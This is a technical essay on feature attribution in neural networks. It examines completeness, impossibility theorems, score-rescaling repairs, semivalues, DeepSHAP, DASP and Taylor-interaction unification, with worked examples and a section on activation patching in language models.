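| Features set to zero | Fall in output | LRP-0 | Integrated Gradients | DeconvNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| x₂ | 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 9 |
| both | 3 | 5 | 3 | 12 |

LRP-0 is exact for each feature alone but wrong for both together, the only case Integrated Gradients gets right. No pair of scores fits every row, because the first two rows require scores of 2 and 3 and the last requires a sum of 3. Scores of 4/3 and 7/3 would miss each row by 2/3, but they add up to 11/3, so they are not complete. Completeness makes the last row exact but leaves larger errors in the others.

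Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they studied satisfy the property for every n only if the model is linear or behaves like a linear one on the task. With N features, just N scores would have to meet a condition for each of the 2ᴺ − 1 nonempty sets of features, so they can't account for interactions between features.

For nonlinear models, Ancona and colleagues measured how close the methods come to satisfying the property. They used networks that classified digits, photographs and film reviews. For each of 1,000 inputs per dataset, they drew 100 random sets of features of each size and computed the Pearson correlation between the sums of scores and the changes in output. Scores from removing one feature at a time did best for small sets, but their correlation declined steadily as the sets grew. For the combined effect of many features, Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated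 Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of an effect. On film reviews, a shallow network behaved almost linearly, and all the methods agreed.

These measurements no longer test magnitude, although the definition does. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number doesn't change a Pearson correlation, and neither does adding a constant to every score, because that changes each sum of n scores by the same amount. In the table above, the scores from all three methods have a correlation of 1 with the falls for single features, even though DeconvNet gives 9 where the output falls by 3. Testing magnitude would require reporting the differences themselves.

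### Patching the inside of a language model

Attribution scores can also describe units inside a network, where researchers can replace activations directly. This experiment is called activation patching. It runs a language model on one sentence, replaces the activation of one component with its value from a second sentence, and records the change in output. Each component needs its own run, so attribution patching estimates the change by multiplying the difference in activation by the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient ρ from LRP:

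estimated change = (a_patch − a) · ρ, where R = a · ρ

The coefficient is the component's relevance per unit of activation. If the activation from the second sentence is zero, the estimate is −R, so the relevance is the predicted drop in the output. On plain ReLU networks, LRP-0's coefficient is the gradient, so the two estimates agree. They differ in transformers because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hold constant the attention weights and the divisors in normalization layers, and use special rules for activation functions and gates.

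The test used 100 pairs of sentences such as "After Ben and Anna went to the shop, Ben gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Anna". The second sentence in each pair had the names swapped, and the measured output was the difference between the two names' scores. RelP agreed with activation patching better than gradients did on all eight models. The gap was widest for the outputs of the feed-forward layers and for the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for gradients and 0.956 for RelP.

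This is much stronger evidence than a ranking, because a high Pearson correlation requires the scores to be roughly proportional to the measured effects. But the correlation would still be 0.956 if every estimate were ten times too large. The experiment also doesn't isolate conservation as the cause. Many of the rules exist to restore conservation but also remove noisy parts of the gradient, and the comparison introduces all the rules at once. In a separate test on subject–verb agreement, RelP identified the responsible parts of a small model about as well as Integrated Gradients, with less computation.

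### Three arguments against completeness

The simplest argument is that a useless method can satisfy completeness. Dividing the change in output equally gives each of n features (f(x) − f(x′))/n, or 1.5 for each input of the example network. These scores always have the right sum but don't show which feature mattered. The upper layers affect only their scale, as with the z⁺ rule in a very deep network. Equal division also satisfies symmetry and additivity, so the only one of the four Shapley axioms it violates is the one for null players. A correct sum is therefore not evidence for the individual scores. Defenders of completeness can accept this, since they propose completeness together with other axioms.

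Srinivas and Fleuret, who introduced FullGrad in 2019, argue that completeness conflicts with another reasonable requirement, which they call weak dependence on the input. It requires that, within each region where a ReLU network is linear, the scores depend only on the linear function and not on the position of the input. In the example network, the points (2, 1) and (20, 10) are in the same region, where f = x₁ + 3x₂ − 2. The scores would have to be the same at both points, but the outputs are 3 and 48, so the scores can't sum to the change from the same baseline at both.

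Their result also covers a looser form of completeness, which requires only that some formula recover the output from the scores and the input. The linear function has three coefficients, 1, 3 and −2, and two scores that depend continuously on them cannot encode all three. FullGrad avoids the conflict by giving the bias its own score.

One can also reject weak dependence for some purposes. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ from two investments. Weak dependence suits an investor deciding where to put the next dollar, who needs only the coefficients 1.05 and 10, whatever the amounts already invested. Completeness suits an investor who wants to know how much of the final capital comes from each investment, which depends on the amounts. Investments of 100,000 and 1,000 dollars, for example, contribute 105,000 and 10,000 dollars.

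*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives the third argument, which concerns methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity (also called additivity), such as Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value. It proves that for any score and any behaviour near the input as one feature varies, some model has exactly that behaviour and receives that score from every such method.

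Two models with a single feature show how this is possible:

f_A = ReLU(x − 1)
f_B = 2x − 3 · ReLU(x − 1)

The models f_A and f_B both return 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 2, so every complete method gives x a score of 1 in both. But raising x slightly from 2 raises f_A and lowers f_B, which peaks at x = 1. Suppose a rejected loan applicant sees only the score and wants to know whether a higher x would help. Any rule for reading the score gives the same answer for both models, and that answer is right for only one of them. If the two models are equally likely, the applicant does no better than guessing.

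The theorem applies only if the class of possible models is flexible enough to contain such constructions, and training might rarely produce them. If the applicant knew that the model was linear, a positive score for a feature above its baseline would show that increasing the feature raises the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* acknowledges that any summary of a model will be the same for some pair of different models. Its result is stronger because it applies to every choice of local behaviour, including opposite ones.

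The theorem doesn't show that incomplete methods are better in general. In the example, the gradient gives the right answers, 1 for f_A and −1 for f_B, because it measures the effect of a small change. DeconvNet has no fixed sum either, but its scores can have the wrong sign, as at (0, 0.5) in the example network. An applicant who can query the model can measure the effect of a small change more directly by raising x slightly and running the model again.

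## Adjusting the scores to fit cooperative game theory

If a method's scores have the wrong sum, one can try to correct the sum afterwards. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn mention that subtracting a method's scores for the baseline from its scores for the input would give the method a baseline, and that multiplying all its scores by a common factor would make it complete. They do not analyse either idea, because these methods have a different purpose, but the example network is enough to test both.

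### What a game-theoretic method divides

In Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's framework, an attribution method divides up synergies. The synergy of a group S is the part of the output that appears only when all its features are present:

Φ_S(x) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S| − |T|) f(x_T)

Here T runs over all subsets of S, and x_T has the features in T at their actual values and the rest at the baseline. In the example network at (2, 1), with baseline (0, 0), x₁ alone changes the output by 0 and x₂ alone by 1. Together they change it by 3, so the synergy of the pair is 3 − 0 − 1 = 2. Game theorists call these synergies Harsanyi dividends.

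Lundstrom and Razaviyayn treat each synergy as a function of the input. They prove that synergies are the only complete account of interactions that satisfies the null-feature axiom and two mild conditions. First, a group of features has no interaction if those features cannot change the output while all other features are at the baseline. Second, a group's interaction stays the same when a function in which that group has no interaction is added to the model.

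The usual axioms then become rules for dividing synergies. Linearity, which extends additivity to weighted sums, lets a method treat each synergy separately. The null-feature axiom allows only members of the group to receive shares, and completeness requires the shares to add up to the whole synergy. These axioms do not determine how to split a synergy within its group. The Shapley value splits it equally, which gives x₁ a score of 0 + 1 and x₂ a score of 1 + 1. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ one third of the pair's synergy and x₂ two thirds, for scores of 2/3 and 7/3. For a product of powers with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients splits the output in proportion to the exponents. In x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, x₁ receives 100/101 of the output, while the Shapley value gives it half.

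To fit this framework, an adjusted method would need to satisfy linearity, produce scores with the right sum, give null features a score of zero, and produce the same scores for every network that computes the same function.

### Three repairs on the example network

A third possible repair is to add the same amount to every score until the total is right. With n features, this equal spreading gives

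φᵢ + (f(x) − f(x′) − Σⱼ φⱼ) / n

The table shows the results of all three repairs at (2, 1) with baseline (0, 0), where complete scores must sum to 3. A unit whose weighted sum is exactly zero counts as inactive.

| Method | Original scores | Subtraction | Rescaling | Equal spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeconvNet, seed 1 | (1, 3) | (0, 0) | (0.75, 2.25) | (0.5, 2.5) |
| DeconvNet, seed f(x) | (3, 9) | (3, 9) | (0.75, 2.25) | (−1.5, 4.5) |
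| Guided backpropagation, seed 1 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Guided backpropagation, seed f(x) | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| LRP-0 | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (1.2, 1.8) | (1, 2) |

Subtraction doesn't produce the right sum in any row. With a seed of 1, DeconvNet gives the same map for every input to this network, so subtracting the baseline map leaves zero. With the output as the seed, the baseline map is zero because f(0, 0) = 0, so the scores don't change. Guided backpropagation's scores with a seed of 1 still sum to 4. If units at zero counted as active, its scores would be (3, 1), with the same sum.

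Subtraction works better for methods that conserve the output. If the scores at x sum to f(x) and those at x′ sum to f(x′), their difference sums to f(x) − f(x′). With (0, 1) as the baseline, the z⁺ rule gives (2, 1) for the input and (0, 1) for the baseline. The difference is (2, 0), which sums to 2, as it should, and matches Integrated Gradients. But scores with the right sum can still be divided unreasonably between the inputs. At the baseline (2, 0), the output and all z⁺ scores are zero, so subtracting them leaves (2, 1). These scores sum to the change in output, 3, but x₁ gets a score of 2 even though its value is the same in the input and the baseline.

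For methods that lose relevance, subtraction is exact only if the same amount is lost at both points. Gradient times input leaves out the bias's share, −2 at both (2, 1) and (2, 0), so subtraction cancels it and gives (2, 3) − (2, 0) = (0, 3). The loss always cancels when the input and the baseline lie in the same linear region, because the difference is the gradient multiplied by the change in each feature. With a baseline of (0, 0), where the bias contributes nothing, the scores still sum to 5.

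Rescaling and equal spreading always give the right sum when they are defined. For DeconvNet, equal spreading depends on the seed the user chooses: x₁ scores 0.5 with a seed of 1 and −1.5 with a seed of f(x). Rescaling gives (0.75, 2.25) with either seed. This is close to the (0.67, 2.33) of Integrated Gradients, but only by coincidence. At (0, 2), where the output is 4, rescaled DeconvNet gives (1, 3), although x₁ is still at its baseline value of 0.

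### What rescaling costs

Rescaling multiplies the scores for a function f by the factor

c(f) = (f(x) − f(x′)) / Σᵢ φᵢ(f)

Suppose the original method is linear, as the gradient is. For the rescaled method to stay linear, the scores for a sum of two functions must satisfy

c(f + g) · (φ(f) + φ(g)) = c(f) · φ(f) + c(g) · φ(g)

Unless φ(f) and φ(g) are multiples of each other, the rescaled scores stay linear only if c(f), c(g) and c(f + g) are equal. Different functions need different factors, so rescaling generally breaks linearity.

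The functions f = ReLU(2x₁ − 1) and g = x₂ each rise from 0 to 1 between a zero baseline and the point (1, 1). Their gradients there are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and rescaling each to add up to its function's rise gives scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The function f + g has the gradient (2, 1) and rises by 2, so its rescaled scores are (4/3, 2/3) instead of (1, 1). Input x₁ now gets part of the credit for g, even though g doesn't depend on it.

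The factor is also undefined when the scores sum to 0. If the output to explain is h₂ of the example network, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation give (1, −1) at (2, 1) with a seed of 1, and no factor makes these scores sum to the output of 1. The transformer maps whose scores summed to 0.00 of the output have nearly the same problem, because tiny rounding errors in the sum would greatly change the factor. If the sum is negative and the output is positive, rescaling reverses the sign of every score. For example, the function ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) has an output of 1 and a gradient of (1, −2) at (3, 1). The gradient's entries sum to −1, so rescaling gives x₂ a score of 2, although x₂ lowers the output.

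For DeconvNet and plain gradients, the rescaled scores also depend on the units of the features. Suppose a model prices a house at 3,000 dollars per square metre plus 10,000 dollars per room. A house of 100 square metres with four rooms is then priced at 340,000 dollars, of which 300,000 come from the area. Both methods return the weights, 3,000 and 10,000, so rescaling assigns about 78,500 dollars to the area. If the same model measures area in square feet, the weight falls to about 279 and rescaling assigns only about 9,200 dollars to the area. Multiplying each weight by its feature's value before rescaling removes this dependence on units and gives the correct 300,000 and 40,000 dollars.

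Multiplying all the scores by the same positive factor leaves their ranking and ratios unchanged, so it could not bring HiLRP's transformer maps closer to the Shapley ranking. It adds only information about the change in output, which the user must already know to compute the factor.

### What equal spreading costs

Equal spreading preserves linearity if the original method is linear. The change in output and the sum of the scores are both linear in f, so the amount added to each score is linear too. This doesn't apply to DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, because their clipping makes them nonlinear.

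Spreading the correction equally over all features violates the null-feature axiom. For ReLU(2x₁ − 1) at (1, 1), the gradient (2, 0) sums to 2, but the output changes by only 1. Equal spreading subtracts ½ from each score, so x₂ gets −0.5 although the function ignores it. Correcting only the scores of features the function depends on returns x₂'s score to zero but breaks linearity. For ReLU(2x₁ − 1) + x₂, it gives (1.5, 0.5), while the scores for the two parts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), add up to (1, 1).

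A method like the gradient is linear and gives null features zero, and the synergy framework offers a way to keep both properties when correcting its scores. The correction computes the discrepancy for each synergy separately and spreads it only over the features in that synergy. Here the excess of 1 comes entirely from ReLU(2x₁ − 1), so the correction changes only x₁'s score and the scores become (1, 1). But separating all the synergies requires the model's output for every subset of features, and those outputs are already enough to compute the exact Shapley value.

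The corrected scores can also be implausible. For x₁³x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the gradient is (3, 1) and the output is 1. The whole function is one synergy, so the correction subtracts 1.5 from each score and leaves (1.5, −0.5). x₂ gets a negative score even though raising it from the baseline never lowers the output.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* claims that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the null-feature axiom and implementation invariance together. A path method adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input on which no feature reverses direction. The repaired gradient in this example satisfies all four axioms, but it gives x₂ a negative score. No path method could do that here, because the derivative with respect to x₂ is never negative between the baseline and the input. The claim therefore needs a further condition, such as ruling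 out negative scores for a feature that can only raise the output.

### Errors that no total can correct

The repairs can't reliably remove credit that a method gives to the wrong feature. Consider the network

f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂)

The last two terms cancel, so x₂ is a null feature. At (1, 1) the output is 1, so complete scores that respect the null-feature axiom must be (1, 0). With a seed of 1, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation block the negative signal to the third unit but let the positive signal through to the second. Both give (1, 1). Rescaling turns this into (½, ½), which still violates the axiom because no positive factor can make the score of x₂ zero.

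The z⁺ rule gives (½, ½) without any adjustment. Its scores already conserve the output and are complete for a zero baseline, so checking the sum would not reveal a problem. If the cancelling terms have weights of 9 and −9, the z⁺ rule and rescaled DeconvNet both give (0.1, 0.9), so the null feature receives nine times as much as the only feature that matters. LRP-0 gives the correct (1, 0) in both cases because it keeps the negative contribution.

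The example also shows a violation of implementation invariance, because the network computes the same function as ReLU(x₁) alone. On that simpler network, all these methods give (1, 0). Rescaling and equal spreading use only the original scores and the change in output, so they cannot detect that the two networks are equivalent.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* demonstrates the violation with another pair of networks, which served earlier to compare DeepLIFT with Integrated Gradients:

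f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1. Neither is positive there, so both networks return zero. At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the two networks different scores, as shown earlier. Both sets of scores are already complete, so neither rescaling nor equal spreading would change them.

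The paper states that LRP also gives different scores for the two networks. But LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator gives (3, −1) for both, because on ReLU networks the rule equals gradient times input, and the gradient doesn't depend on the implementation. The scores differ if one returns the bias's share to the inputs to restore conservation. In f, the bias of −1 is at the outer unit, and splitting it equally between that unit's two inputs gives (2.5, −1.5). In g, the bias is at a unit that receives only x₁, so x₁ takes all of it and the scores are (2, −1). Each pair now sums to the output, but the scores depend on where the network applies its bias.

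### Game theory without a fixed total

Fitting a method into game theory doesn't have to mean making it complete. In 1981, Pradeep Dubey, Abraham Neyman and Robert Weber studied semivalues, which keep most of the Shapley value's properties but not efficiency. A semivalue averages the changes that a player causes by joining different groups:

φᵢ = Σ_S p_|S| · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The weights p are never negative, depend only on the size of the group S, and add up to 1 over all groups that player i can join. The Shapley value gives every group size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives every group the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ for n players.

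The two values differ in a game whose result is 1 if all three players take part and 0 otherwise. Each player can join four possible groups of the others, counting the empty group, but changes the result only by joining the group that contains both. The Banzhaf value therefore gives each player ¼, for a total of ¾, while the Shapley value gives each player ⅓, for a total of 1. The Banzhaf total can also exceed the game's result. If any two of the three players are enough to make the result 1, each player changes the result for two of the four groups and receives ½, for a total of 1.5.

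Semivalues replace efficiency with another rule that fixes their size. If the players don't interact, each must receive exactly what it adds alone. Multiplying all the scores by ten would violate this rule, so a semivalue has a fixed scale even though its total varies from game to game. The size of a score can therefore be meaningful without completeness.

Removing one feature at a time from the full input is also a semivalue, with all the weight on the largest group. In the example network it gives (2, 3), the same as LRP-0, but the two don't agree in general. For ReLU(2x₁ − 1) at x₁ = 1, LRP-0 gives 2, while every semivalue gives 1, because x₁ is the only player and it changes the output by 1.

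DeconvNet's scores of (3, 9) can't be a semivalue for the example network. Joining a group changes the output by 0 or 2 for x₁ and by 1 or 3 for x₂, and a semivalue is a weighted average of these changes, so each score must lie within its input's range. Rescaling to (0.75, 2.25) puts both scores in range, but x₁ would need a weight of 0.375 on joining second and x₂ a weight of 0.625, while a semivalue uses the same weights for both. Integrated Gradients also fails this test, but for a good reason, since it belongs to the theory of continuous games and uses points between the baseline and the input.

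Game theorists sometimes rescale Banzhaf values to sum to the total, but this again breaks additivity. In the game that needs all three players, rescaling raises each player's value from ¼ to ⅓. Suppose we add a second game that is worth 1 whenever player 1 takes part. The Banzhaf values of the combined game are 5/4, ¼ and ¼, and rescaling them to the total of 2 gives player 1 a share of 10/7. Rescaling the two games separately and adding the results gives player 1 only 4/3.

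### Rebuilding the backward pass around Shapley values

Another approach is to design the propagation rules around the Shapley value. DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with the SHAP methods, computes Shapley values for small components of a network and combines them backward from the output to the input, much as DeepLIFT combines its multipliers. This takes little computation because each component is simple. Shapley values can be computed exactly for a weighted sum, a ReLU has only one input, and max-pooling over N inputs needs on the order of N² evaluations.

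Ancona, Öztireli and Gross point out that the combined result generally isn't the Shapley value of the whole network, because Shapley values don't obey a chain rule. One unit of the example network, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), shows the problem. At (2, 1), x₁ alone raises the unit's output from 0 to 1, x₂ alone leaves it at 0, and both together raise it to 2. The Shapley values are therefore 1.5 and 0.5. DeepSHAP assigns the ReLU's whole change of 2 to the weighted sum and then divides it between the features in the ratio 2 to 1, which gives 4/3 and 2/3. These scores correctly add up to 2, but the method doesn't evaluate the ReLU with only one feature present. According to the same paper, DeepSHAP with a fixed zero baseline is equivalent to DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. On the full example network it therefore gives (2/3, 7/3) rather than the Shapley values of (1, 2).

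Their own method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), approximates the Shapley value of the whole network. It uses the fact that a feature's Shapley value is its average effect on a random group of k other features, averaged again over all sizes k. Instead of trying many groups, DASP calculates how each first-layer unit varies over groups of the same size. If m features are available and their contributions wᵢxᵢ to the unit have mean μ and variance σ², the weighted sum over a random group has

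mean kμ and variance kσ² (m − k)/(m − 1)

before the bias. DASP treats this sum as normally distributed. It then passes means and variances through the network instead of single activations, using known formulas for each type of layer. It does this once with the feature and once without it, and the difference between the mean outputs is the feature's expected effect. With N features this takes on the order of N² passes instead of 2ᴺ, and fewer if one tests only some group sizes.

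The normal distribution introduces an error at each ReLU. Suppose two other features contribute 4 and −2, and the group contains one of them. The weighted sum is 4 or −2 with equal probability, so the ReLU's average output is 2. A normal distribution with the same mean (1) and variance (9) gives about 1.76. The approximation improves when many features contribute to the sum. DASP also treats the units of a layer as independent and makes a new approximation at each layer, so it loses the Shapley value's implementation invariance. Applying a second ReLU to the first one's output leaves the function unchanged but moves the estimate from 1.76 to 1.99.

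Ancona, Öztireli and Gross tested DASP on three networks. For a network that rates the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features, they could compute exact Shapley values, which took 262,144 evaluations for each of 100 test samples. For DNA sequences and images of digits, they estimated the values by sampling until the results settled, which took about four hours for 50 digits. DASP came closer to these values than Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or removing one feature at a time. Sampling needed many more evaluations to match DASP, but eventually did better.

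They measured average error as well as rank correlation, so this test, unlike most of those in the previous section, checks the size of the scores. It shows how well a method approximates the Shapley value for a zero baseline, but not whether the Shapley value is the right explanation.

### Fourteen methods in one formula

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, take the opposite route. They leave the methods as they are and describe each one by how it divides the same set of effects. The score of feature i is

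aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ψ(j) + Σ_S wᵢ_S J(S)

where ψ(j) is the effect of feature j alone and J(S) is the interaction of a group S with at least two members. They obtain both from a Taylor expansion around the baseline and prove that J(S) equals the Harsanyi dividend, so these are again the synergies. The methods differ in their weights w.

The fourteen methods fall into three groups:

- Removing features: two versions of occlusion (for single features and for patches), Prediction Difference and the Shapley value.
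- Using gradients: gradient times input, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients.
- Propagating backward: the ε-rule, the αβ-rule, deep Taylor decomposition, DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT with either its Rescale or its RevealCancel rule.

An earlier version, *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), lists DeepLIFT averaged over several baselines instead of Prediction Difference. Neither version lists DeconvNet or guided backpropagation. The 2021 paper focuses on methods that analyse the difference in output between the input and a baseline, and it groups these two with methods that analyse small changes around the input. The framework therefore covers LRP but doesn't connect DeconvNet to game theory.

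Deng and colleagues explain the weights with a model that recognizes a study room:

f = 3 · book + 2 · desk · lamp · book

Each variable is 1 if its object is present and 0 otherwise. With all three present, the output is 5. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally among the three objects and gives the book another 3, so the book scores 3⅔ and the desk and lamp score ⅔ each. Occlusion gives the whole interaction to each object, so the scores are 5, 2 and 2, which sum to 9.

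They consider a method faithful if it assigns each independent effect entirely to its own feature and divides all of each interaction among only the features involved. The Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule meet these requirements. Fitting the formula is a much weaker condition, because a method can fit it with weights that assign an effect to the wrong feature.

The 2021 paper shows that deep Taylor decomposition, which it identifies with the z⁺ rule, transfers the effects of inputs with negative contributions to those with positive ones. In the null-feature example, the three hidden units contribute 1, 1 and −1 to the output, but the z⁺ rule gives them ½, ½ and 0, so the first two units share the −1 that belongs to the third. The αβ-rule has a similar fault. According to the paper, both rules have a property comparable to completeness but do not assign contributions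 correctly, and it calls them improper for attribution.

The unification fits gradient times input less well than the formula implies. The 2023 paper says the method uses only the independent effect of each feature. But in the study-room function, the desk has no independent effect, and gradient times input gives it a score of 2, all from the interaction. The claim holds for a linear approximation that uses the slopes at the input, but not for the function itself expanded around the baseline. The 2021 paper avoids this by expanding around the input. The same objection applies to the ε-rule, which both papers equate with gradient times input on ReLU networks.

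The expansion also requires a smooth function, so both papers replace ReLUs with a smooth approximation. In the example network, h₂ and h₃ have a kink at the baseline (0, 0), so no Taylor expansion exists there. The synergy of 2 between x₁ and x₂ is still defined, because calculating it requires only the outputs at four points. For several of the backward methods, including DeepLIFT and the αβ-rule, the 2021 derivations describe the step from one layer to the next. As with DeepSHAP, a correct division at every layer does not guarantee a correct division among the inputs.
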